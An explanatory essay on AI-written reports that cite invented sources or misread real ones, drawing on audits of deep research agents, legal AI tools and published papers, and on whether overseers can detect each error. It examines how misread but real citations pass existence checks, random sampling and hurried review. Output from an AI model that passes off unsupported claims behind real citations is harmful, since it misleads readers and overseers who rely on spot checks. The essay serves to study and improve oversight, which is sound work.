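# Misread sources and invented sources in AI-written work: which is harder to oversee

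## What it means to invent a source and to misread one

AI systems that write reports usually add citations so that readers can trace each statement to its origin. A system can invent a source by citing a work that does not exist, or misread one by citing a real work for something it does not support. People who approve AI-written work need to catch both errors, and several researchers hold that reviewers are more likely to miss a misread source than an invented one.

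A case from finance shows what a misread source looks like. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, AI systems that search many web pages and write a report with citations, on the kind of stock analysis that investment banks sell. One agent wrote that the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation in February 2024. It cited a real government page, the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon’s Marketplace*. The agent got the regulator, the company and the outcome right, but the page's timetable puts the closure on 3 November, and the rest of the page makes clear that the year was 2023. The page also says that the CMA approved a trustee to monitor Amazon's compliance on 5 February 2024, so the agent may have confused the two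 dates.

In the same tests, an agent also invented a source. It correctly put the value of the chip-software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion, but cited a press release at an address that returned a "not found" error. Haque and colleagues looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed.

### Claims, sources and the two errors

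A *claim* is a statement with a citation to support it, and a *source* is the work or web page cited. A *fabricated source* is a cited work that does not exist. A *misreading* is a claim attributed to a real source that does not support it, whatever the cause and whether or not the claim is true.

The words "whatever the cause" are needed because a source can count as misread even when nobody has read it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology article about male moths and the scent of younger females that appeared as a reference in a paper on organic materials in electronics. A fault in the system that turns article identifiers into links had attached the moth article to thousands of unrelated studies. The citing authors had not misunderstood the article, but a reader who followed the reference would have found no support for the sentence that cited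 it.

Both errors predate AI. According to *GhostCite* (2026), a large analysis of citations in research papers, early citation studies found wrong author names, wrong years and sources that did not exist. Scholars also copied references from one another without opening the original. Language models can now produce convincing references in bulk, because references follow a rigid template that a model can fill in without looking anything up.

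Invented and misread sources are both commonly called "hallucinations", which hides the difference between them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research, found companies using the word in incompatible senses. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this was true only in the sense that the links led to real legal documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard. When they asked the LexisNexis tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case that another judge had decided.

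### Kinds of misreading

Liu and colleagues sorted wrong citations into nine categories and found a published example of each except the catch-all. A shorter list is enough here, and most of the examples below come from their collection.

The simplest misreading is a wrong detail, such as the date in the Amazon case. A paper on HIV care cited a source for its claim that 32% of patients dropped out before treatment. The figure in the source was 23%, and it included early deaths as well as dropouts. Names can also be wrong, as when a source on diabetic retinopathy was cited as evidence about diabetic macular oedema, a related but distinct eye condition.

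A contradiction states the opposite of what the source found. For example, one paper stated that the mice in a study it cited had shown no human ACE2 in their guts, but the study had reported it there, most abundantly in the colon. ACE2 is the receptor that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells.

An addition mixes supported and unsupported claims in one sentence. For example, a paper linked high body-mass index to heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, and cited a pooled analysis of 97 studies with 1.8 million participants. The analysis was about heart disease and stroke and did not examine cancer. A reader who checked only the beginning of the list would find those claims supported.

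A claim can overstate the strength or scope of a source's finding. It overstates strength when it presents a correlation as causation, and scope when, for instance, it extends a finding about Twitter to all social media.

Selective quotation can mislead even when every quoted word is accurate. Suppose a writer wanted to show that Amazon had broken the law, and quoted the phrase "suspected breaches of competition law by Amazon" from the CMA's page. Further down the page, the CMA notes that it "has not reached a view" on whether it has enough evidence of an infringement. A reader who saw only the quote would not know that.

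The remaining kind credits a source with a view that it only reports. In 2011 a team of researchers published a count of the focus groups used in studies across 220 papers. The number ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5. Another team later ran three focus groups and cited this count among the studies that had "recommended" that number. The original team replied that they had not recommended any sample size. They reviewed 205 articles that referred to their study and reported that about half of those they included presented their description as advice.

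These kinds are not always easy to tell apart. When two annotators independently labelled the same wrong citations, Liu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.76 on one sample of 15 and 0.63 on another of 49. Even whether a number is wrong can be disputed. One source described a dataset with 278 more entries than its predecessor, and the citing sentence gave 300. The annotators marked this as an error, while the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked out the exact difference and accepted 300 as a fair approximation.

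### Borderline cases

A reference can contain real details and still not match any existing work. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, counts a reference as fabricated if it combines real-looking authors, titles and journals into a work that nobody wrote. A reference to a real paper with a slightly wrong year is different, because the error often comes from the database where the tool got the record. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also distinguishes between a paper that does not exist and a real paper with corrupted details. A workable test is whether the details still lead a reader to one particular work. A correct title with the wrong author list is a faulty reference to a real source, while a source is fabricated if nobody published the title, even if the reference names a well-known author and a genuine journal. A wrong volume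 number is a bibliographic mistake rather than a fabrication or a misreading.

Invented quotes from real works are harder to classify. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's AI research tool invented a paragraph and attributed it to the US Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The paragraph stated that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, which means that a court cannot waive them. Under the definitions above this is a misreading, since the source is real and does not support the claim. But it resembles a fabricated source in one respect, because anyone with the text can search for the words and find them missing. For that reason some classifications put false quotes in a separate category. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, has separate labels for fabricated authorities, false quotes and misrepresented authorities.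 *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, is famous because lawyers submitted nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT, but the database records one false quote and seven misrepresented authorities in it as well as ten fabricated ones.

A dead link is weak evidence that a source was invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) classifies a dead link as "stale" if the Wayback Machine has an old copy of the page and "hallucinated" if it doesn't. The archive is incomplete, so this method can label a link "hallucinated" even though the page once existed.

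### The ladder of checks

An overseer, the person or AI system that must decide whether to accept another system's work, can check a citation at several depths. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) proposes three stages for university examiners: look the work up, compare its details, then ask whether it supports the claim. Quotes need a separate stage, and support needs two, one for each scale, which makes five in total.

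| Question | What an overseer needs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | An index or a web address | Fabricated sources |
| Do its details match? | The full record in the index | Faulty references, and references assembled from real parts |
| Is the quote there? | The text of the work | Invented or altered quotes |
| Does the passage support the claim? | The passage and a judgement | Wrong details, contradictions, additions, overstatement |
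| Does the whole document support it? | The full text and a judgement | Selective quotation, and views that the source only reports |

The top two rows make up an *existence check*. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that anyone can look up in a registry such as Crossref, and software can compare the registered title, authors and year with the reference. The check is almost mechanical, although a real work can look invented if it is missing from the registry.

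The middle row requires the text itself, which may be behind a paywall. If software finds the exact quoted words in that text, the result is a *verified quote*. The words in a verified quote were not invented, but they may not bear on the claim.

The bottom two rows are *support checks*, which require judgement. Magesh and colleagues describe how a lawyer checking a legal citation has to open the source, read and understand it, weigh its authority and compare it with the statement in the answer. Ali and Elawady advise examiners to run the lookups on an entire bibliography but to check support only for a sample, starting with the citations behind a dissertation's central claims, because checking support takes much longer.

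The page cited for the Amazon claim exists, its title matches, and the agent offered no quote to search for, so the misreading appears only when someone compares the sentence with the timetable. That comparison is easy because a single line settles it. The focus-group citation would be harder to check, because the source is about the number of groups, and a checker has to notice that it reports a count rather than recommending one.

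### Support is not the same as truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal account of when a source supports a statement. It considers a statement *s* that a system makes at time *t* and that makes sense on its own, with its pronouns and references filled in. The statement is "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS, if the system supplies *P*, an identified part or parts of a body of documents, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", understanding *s* as of time *t*.

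In the opening example, the test sentence is "According to the CMA's page, the investigation closed in February 2024", and nobody who had seen the page would affirm it. The definition refers to a generic hearer because a source rarely supports a claim word for word. People fill in ordinary inferences, and they differ about how many to allow. Liu and colleagues describe a case where a source discussed training data for an "intent classifier", software that works out what a user wants, and the sentence citing it mentioned "user questions". The human annotators thought the source implied this, but five of eight AI models marked it as an error.

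The definition leaves out whether *s* is true. A faithful report of a mistaken source passes, and a true statement with an irrelevant citation fails. Truth and support therefore combine in four ways:

| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | The US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |
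| **The claim is false** | Courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, citing a decision that describes that standard | The Amazon investigation closed in February 2024, citing the CMA's page |

Misreadings fill the right-hand column, and those in which the claim is true do occur in practice. In tests by Haque and colleagues, an agent wrote that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, which other evidence confirmed, but cited an article that did not mention the number of shares. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination, along with plainly false answers, because it wrongly presents the source as support.

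The abortion example, at the bottom left, comes from a LexisNexis answer that relied on the description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in a later decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* still stands, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer was wrong about current law. A strict reader could say that *Reynolds* supports the statement only as of the day the court issued the decision, which is why the formal definition includes a time. A checker who compared the answer with the cited passage would still find that they agree. All five rungs of the ladder test the link between a claim and its source, so a false claim can pass all of them.

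### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let a weaker or busier overseer supervise work that it could not fully check alone. One approach has a second AI system criticise the work of the first. Another breaks a large judgement into small ones that a person can make. Citations are an everyday version of this, since a reader who cannot repeat a week of research can still open a source and compare a passage with the sentence that cites it. The time this saves depends on how many passages there are and how thoroughly each one must be checked. Google's Gemini deep research agent produced an average of 113 web addresses per question in the data that Rao and colleagues analysed. At five minutes each, a person would need more than nine hours to compare them all with the text. The same researchers wrote an 83-line program to test whether the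 addresses work.

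## The case that misreadings are harder to oversee

Librarians, legal scholars and teachers have all argued that a misread source is harder to catch than an invented one. Tay writes that a database match can show that a paper is real but not that it supports the sentence citing it, and calls misreadings "harder to detect". Magesh and colleagues describe answers that misuse real cases as "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright", because the errors are subtler. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the same study for general readers, suggests that such citations may be "even more pernicious" than invented cases, since a lawyer who sees a genuine authority may trust the answer too much. Both claims are tentative, and the Stanford researchers graded the answers of legal AI tools but did not test how often lawyers caught the errors.

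The University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn't real evidence*, by the engineering teacher Young No, comes closer to the experience of checking. It describes an assignment in which students made both errors. They received assumed values for a simulation of engineered tissue, such as cell density and the oxygen diffusion rate, and had to find a credible reference for each value and quote the relevant passage. Most did this properly, but a few cited papers that did not appear to exist, and others cited real papers but gave quotes that were not in them.

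A marker could often spot a nonexistent paper fairly quickly. If the paper was real, the marker had to open it, search for the quoted words and check whether the claim appeared elsewhere in the text. If it was a scanned image, search might not work and the marker had to read sections by eye. Even if the quote was missing, the paper might still support the student's value. Biological measurements vary, so the assignment accepted any value within a reasonable range, and the marker had to judge whether the paper's figures were close enough.

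### Looking up a source and reading it

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) observe in *Phantom References*, a study of invented references in conference papers, that a reference either leads to a real work with compatible authors or does not. Judging a technical claim, by contrast, often takes an expert.

Software can even confirm that a cited source exists before a reader sees the answer. Tay describes a common design for academic search tools, in which the tool gives each retrieved paper a short tag and the language model cites papers only by tag. Code then rejects any tag that matches no retrieved paper and replaces the rest with full references. The same code cannot check whether the model described the tagged paper correctly.

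A work can exist without supporting a given claim, so logically no number of lookups can replace reading it. Whether lookups are easy and give clear results is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the quality of the index. A missing record can make a real work look invented, and a false reference assembled from real parts can look genuine. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in AI survey papers, two such references carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a tool that checked only the identifier would have passed them.

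Search engines can mislead too. Google Scholar creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traces a nonexistent article that had 43 citations there. When asked to find the article, the free version of ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that it existed, based on a web page that only cited it.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the source's text, not just an index entry, and some overseers cannot get the text. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a study of invented and misused citations in court filings, point out that people who represent themselves in court lack access to commercial legal databases. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 more,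 and 87.7% of those surveyed named lack of time as an obstacle to checking whether citations support claims. One interviewee said that a reviewer who does not know a field well cannot verify 90% of its citations.

Expertise helps a checker even after they have found the right passage. In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised participants' full intellectual property rights in content they had made in the online game *Second Life*. The court's opinion contains nearly those words, but in describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. A checker who matched the wording without noticing whose position it was would have accepted the citation.

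Checking whether a source supports a claim also gives a less clear-cut result than checking whether the source exists. According to *SemanticCite* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing citations with full texts, a yes-or-no label misses partial support, where a source backs the core of a claim but lacks some of its context. An overseer then has to decide how much missing context to accept.

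### Proving that support is absent

A single passage can show that a source supports a claim, but to show that it doesn't, a checker has to rule out every passage. A checker who has read nine pages of a ten-page article without finding support still has to read the tenth.

Many misreadings take much less work to check. One line of the timetable on the CMA's page showed that the date given for the Amazon decision was wrong, and a contradiction is usually as quick to confirm once the checker finds the right place. Checking takes much more work when the source doesn't address the claim.

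A reader who finds a supporting passage may still need to read further. LexisNexis's tool cited a Missouri Supreme Court decision as its source for a state law that made unauthorised camping on state-owned land a crime. Magesh and colleagues found that the decision describes the law but also strikes it down. A reader who stopped at the description would have judged the citation sound.

The logical point applies equally to invented sources, because proving that a work does not exist would mean searching everywhere it might be. Existence checks are easier in practice because publishers register most journal articles in a few searchable indexes, so a failed search is strong evidence that an article does not exist. No comparable index lists the claims that each document supports. The gap is narrower where records are scattered, as with court decisions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that checking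 a legal citation can take significant time, especially when the case does not exist. The difference between the two errors therefore depends on libraries and databases, and better tools for searching inside documents could reduce it.

### The missing warning sign

A link to an invented page usually fails when somebody clicks it, but a link to a misread source opens a real document, often on the right subject, and a hurried reader may take that as confirmation.

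In 2025, staff at Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, reviewed articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. They expected to find invented sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that they mostly found real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them, a problem the organisation considered "far more insidious". Most of the edits it reverted had seemed acceptable on a cursory review.

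A much older example is a short letter published in 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later papers cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Fang and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis which found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. Reading the letter takes little time, so the error more likely lasted because the letter was real and on the right topic, and few people saw a reason to check it.

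This step is a claim about psychology that logic alone cannot establish. Readers who open no links get no warning of either error, because invented references look as plausible on the page as genuine ones. The difference arises only for readers who do some checking and stop early, as the reviewers interviewed by Fang and colleagues did. They tended to start from trust and check selectively, concentrating on the claims that mattered most to the paper. One said that of a hundred citations, perhaps three to five were truly important. Several had recently become more suspicious of citations because of AI-generated references. If that suspicion leads reviewers mainly to check whether works exist, they will trust descriptions of those works as much as before.

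### What a failed check proves

A claim may be true even if its cited source does not support it. Wiki Education presents this as part of what makes misreadings troublesome, because an editor who finds one cannot tell whether to delete the sentence or look for a better source. The point is sound, but it also applies to invented sources. The press release cited for the price of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys was invented, yet the price was correct, and an editor who found the dead link would have faced the same choice.

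An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked it, which gives an overseer reason to doubt the rest of the work. According to Tay, Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. The publisher did not need to show that any statement in the book was false. A misreading is weaker grounds for retraction, because careful people also misread sources. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* lists time pressure, copying slips and simple misinterpretation among the innocent causes.

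An author can also dispute that the source was misread, which matters when a penalty depends on proof. The preprint server arXiv can ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI-generated content. Tay reports that its examples are invented references and chatbot comments or placeholder data left in the text. An overstated finding would rarely meet that standard, since the author could defend it as a reasonable reading, and trained annotators sometimes disagree about such cases.

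How well the defence works depends on the mistake. Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had treated a lender's receipt of collateral as the return of part of a fraudulently obtained loan. The Court had held the opposite, so the error can't be defended as a matter of interpretation. Wrong dates and figures are similarly hard to defend. Misreadings are easiest to defend when they overstate a source's scope or strength, so this step in the argument is an empirical claim about only some misreadings.

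### The cost of reading everything

The time needed to check a report for misreadings grows in proportion to its number of citations. If it takes 15 minutes to check whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, checking 100 citations takes 25 hours.

The automated part of an existence check is cheap, at about four cents a paper in one large scan by Russinovich and colleagues. Most of the work is in checking the references that software cannot match, which Ali and Elawady recommend reviewing by hand rather than rejecting automatically. In a small test by Tay, software marked 7 of 100 references from two academic search tools as suspicious, and all 7 were real. Resolving them would take 70 minutes, assuming 10 minutes each. On these figures, a full support check takes about 21 times as long as a full existence check that includes resolving the false alarms.

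The result depends heavily on the 15 minutes, and measurements from related tasks suggest a wide range:

| Time per support check | Time for 100 citations | Where such a time might apply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | Short factual claims and web pages |
| 15 minutes | 25 hours | The assumption used here |
| 60 minutes | 100 hours | Technical claims that require close reading |

The low figure comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), in which professional annotators checked statements in AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Each judgement took about three minutes. With three annotators per claim, checking cost about $7.50 a claim, or $750 for 100. The annotators' work was easier because the researchers had already broken the answers into single statements and collected up to ten candidate web pages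 for each.

At the other end, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepFact* that verifying one claim in a deep research report can take hours, and that a report can contain hundreds of claims. They checked each claim against the wider literature, which is more work than comparing it with one cited source, so their figure is better read as an upper limit.

The model also counts every citation as a separate job. In practice, the second citation of an article takes less work to check than the first, because the checker has already read the article. Obscure sources, however, increase the work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson compared eight ChatGPT models released over about two years and found that newer ones put more citations in each legal document and drew on less familiar cases, which are harder to verify.

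Whether 25 hours is too much depends on how long the work would have taken without AI. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing 178 articles, and the organisation concluded that its staff could have researched and written such articles themselves in far less time. Magesh and colleagues describe the same dilemma for lawyers, who can check every proposition by hand and lose the promised efficiency, or skip the checks and risk neglecting their professional duties. The law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one AI product but, according to Stanford HAI, developed no firm measure of its benefit because checking the output took so much work.

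### What a random sample can find

An overseer who cannot read every source can read a sample. Young No recommends this to markers, and Ali and Elawady recommend it to dissertation examiners. Sampling is rarely needed to catch invented sources, since software can look up every source on the list.

Suppose each citation independently has probability *p* of being a misreading, and the overseer checks *n* of them at random. The chance that all *n* checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of citations are misreadings, 20 checks find none with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In those cases, the overseer would approve the report after five hours of checking without having seen an error.

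To have a 95% chance of finding at least one misreading, the overseer needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of checks needed.

| Share of citations that are misreadings | Chance that 20 checks find none | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 15 minutes each |
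|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 7¼ hours |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 14¾ hours |
| 2% | 67% | 149 | 37¼ hours |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 74¾ hours |

These figures apply to a large body of work, such as a year's output from one system. A single report with 100 citations does not have 149 to check. If 5 of its 100 citations are misreadings and the overseer never checks the same one twice, 20 checks would miss all five 32% of the time. The overseer would need 45 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 2 misreadings in 100, the overseer would need 78 checks for the same chance.

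The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to fail. In most of the Wikipedia articles that the detector flagged, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. When errors are concentrated like this, a bad report is easy to recognise, but a clean sample from one report is a poor guide to the next. If a system misreads half the citations in one report out of ten and none in the other nine, its average error rate is still 5%. An overseer who picks one of those reports at random and checks 20 of its citations will find no errors about 90% of the time, compared with 36% if errors were independent. Checking one citation in each of 20 different reports brings the chance of finding no errors back to 36%.

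The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every misreading in the sample, which Huang and colleagues give reason to doubt. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. That test covered truth as well as citation errors, so the figure does not apply directly to misreadings. But if a checker recognised 60% of misreadings, a true rate of 5% would look like 3%. The chance of finding none in 20 checks would rise to 54%, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would take 99 checks instead of 59.

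Finding one misreading may be enough to send a report back, but it doesn't correct any others. If 5 of a report's 100 citations are misreadings, a random sample of 20 will on average include one of them and leave out the other four. An overseer who needs every citation to be right still has to check all 100, which takes 25 hours.

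## The case that the difference is small or shrinking

There are three arguments against the view that misreadings are much harder to oversee than invented sources. Many invented references also get published, AI systems can now read sources cheaply, and a misreading at least leaves readers a real source they can use to correct it.

### Invented references also get through

If invented sources were easy to catch, few would survive moderation and peer review. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

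The researchers looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two catalogues of academic work, and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to discard entries that were not academic references, extracted the remaining titles more carefully, and searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

A title can fail to match because it is obscure or garbled, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the failures above the rate from before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable. By August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in the four collections for 2025. They consider this conservative, partly because the test does not detect real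 titles with invented authors.

Subtracting a baseline guards against serious errors in how software extracts citations. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* put the share of unresolvable citations in AI survey papers at 17%. The re-audit withdrew that figure because the software had joined identifiers to the text after them, lost the spaces in titles and mistaken table fragments for references. The software makes similar errors on older papers, so they largely cancel out when researchers compare one period with another.

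Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the preprints' invented references.

A second audit, which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, started from identifiers instead of titles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with an identifier, the team retrieved the registered record and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If the two disagreed, they searched for the cited work in four databases. They classed the reference as an ordinary error if they found the work and as fabricated if they didn't. Among 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabricated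 ones in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits differ widely on the scale of the problem. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team counted there in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the 23% of references that, according to HealthDay, Topaz's team excluded because they had no PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the team could catch a reference to one only if it carried another article's identifier.

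Russinovich and colleagues audited papers accepted at four computer science conferences. They counted a reference as hallucinated if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong, but not if only the year or venue was wrong. Their program, RefChecker, looked for each reference in several databases and searched the web for any it could not find, at a cost of about four cents a paper. In 2025, about one paper in 20 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some award-winning papers had them too.

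### Missed because nobody looked

One reply is that these references passed because nobody looked them up, not because they are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues note that arXiv's moderation was never designed to audit reference lists. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that "most people assume someone is checking."

Conference organisers who checked for invented references found them quickly. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe running a tool called Hallucinator while chairing two conferences. It helped them find invented references in 8 of 408 submissions to one and 11 of 298 to the other. The tool took 22 minutes to check 9,777 citations across another conference's 187 papers. Scanning is also cheap, even for the largest conferences. At four cents a paper, scanning all 21,575 valid submissions to the main track of NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $860.

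However, some reviewers had been looking for invented citations. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported 100 of them in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The conference's board said it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). At ACL, a conference on language technology, reviewers caught many nonexistent references in 2026. But when ACL (2026) ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers and had experts confirm the results, it still found more than 100 papers with such references.

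An instruction to flag hallucinations does not require anyone to look up every reference, and invented references are hard to recognise by eye. Those in the *Lancet* audit were on topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. Stringhini and Blackburn describe an invented reference so plausible that its supposed author, a fellow conference chair, had to check their own publication list to be sure they had not written it.

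The reply therefore holds in a narrower form. Looking up references easily exposes invented ones, which are hard to spot by reading, but it does not easily expose misreadings. Zhao and colleagues themselves call nonexistent titles "the most detectable form of the problem" and say that reliable methods for finding misused real sources are still in development. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made a similar criticism of the *Lancet* audit, calling it "low-hanging fruit" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

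Many misreadings, like many invented sources, survive because reviewers seldom open the sources. If people check for neither error, survival rates in published papers cannot show which is harder to find.

Lookups also take more human work than you would expect from the four-cent cost. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated after manual checks. Checking all 464 would take about 77 hours at ten minutes each, though ten minutes may be far too high an estimate. When Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator on 50 of the NeurIPS papers, it flagged 172 references. They sorted through these "in a matter of minutes", using prepared links to Google Scholar, and confirmed 107.

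Lookups may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that do not exist. Their method accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have accepted an invented title that enough authors had copied. Stringhini and Blackburn also found invented references on Google Scholar, and noted that none seemed to have a PDF. An overseer can still expose such a reference by asking for the document itself, not just its record, but that takes longer and fails for genuine works that are not online.

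### Machines can read the sources

The estimate of 25 hours to check 100 citations for support assumed that a person does the reading. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that gives this job to a language model. The tool finds every sentence in a manuscript that has a citation, checks that the reference exists and downloads the cited paper if it can find a free copy. The model then reads the full text, picks out the relevant passages and judges whether they support the sentence.

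The manuscripts tested had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims. The tool took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, or roughly ten seconds a claim, compared with the 15 minutes assumed for a person. Finding and downloading papers usually took most of that time, and the model's processing never took more than 6.3 minutes.

The checker described in *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) runs on one consumer graphics card with openly available models. It first selects the sections of a source closest in meaning to the claim being checked, which cuts the number of model calls for a typical paper from about 2,000 to 800. A first run on a paper with 50 references, 30 of them downloadable, takes up to half an hour. Running the check locally also avoids a restriction at several large AI conferences, which forbid reviewers to upload confidential submissions to cloud services.

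Prices for a related task suggest that cloud services are affordable too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), commercial models searched whole papers for planted errors at $0.34 to $2.41 a paper. These prices are only a rough guide, because comparing every citation with its source involves more reading. At the top price, reviewing every main-track submission to NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $52,000. That is 60 times the cost of looking up the references, but a small sum for a conference of that size.

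A machine reader can also find errors that a lookup would miss. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write and check research papers. An earlier version of the system had written a paper with nine references, all of them real, but the developers later ran a newer citation auditor on it and found two misreadings. The paper said that MentorNet, a method for training models on unreliable data, selects the examples on which a model makes the smallest errors, but MentorNet learns how much weight to give each example. The paper also credited a survey with a way of grouping the field that the survey does not use. A person would normally need to know the sources to notice these mistakes, though one paper is too few to establish how often such an auditor succeeds.

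Having software read the sources would remove much of the difficulty of proving that they do not support a claim, because each extra page costs almost nothing to process. If the software's verdicts were reliable, checking whether a source supports a claim would cost only a few dollars more than checking whether it exists, instead of requiring hours of extra expert time.

The best reply is that a machine can't check a claim against a source it can't open. Mocan and colleagues tried to retrieve 992 references from 23 papers and obtained the full text of 57.6%. The rate was 86% in both computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Better software would find some of the missing papers, since about a quarter of them had free copies that the tool overlooked. But 231 of the missing papers, or 23% of all the references, had no free copy anywhere. Checking that a paper exists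 works just as well for these, because publishers make the bibliographic record public even when they charge for the article.

Partial access to a source can be worse than none. Reviewers who tried the tool reported that it sometimes retrieved only the free opening pages of a paywalled paper, then returned "Not Supported" without warning that it could not read the rest.

How much this obstacle matters depends on who is checking what. A publisher or university library can obtain texts that a lone reviewer cannot. Deep research agents often cite web pages, which an overseer can usually open, and an agent could save a copy of each page as it reads it. The argument that relies on reading taking little effort is much stronger for these reports than for a medical paper.

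Even when every source is open, an overseer who uses a second AI system to check whether a source supports a claim has to decide whether to trust its judgement. That depends on how accurate its judgements are, however low the price. A failed lookup is easier to verify, because anyone can confirm that the source is missing from the index by repeating the search.

### Readers can correct a misreading from its source

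Stringhini and Blackburn considered that AI systems might use their tool to check that every reference they produce exists. They thought this would still be an improvement, because later checkers would benefit from "having an existing reference to compare claims against". In the stock-analysis tests, anyone who opened the regulator's page could correct the date of the Amazon decision, but the invented press release about Synopsys gave readers no way to confirm the price without starting a new search.

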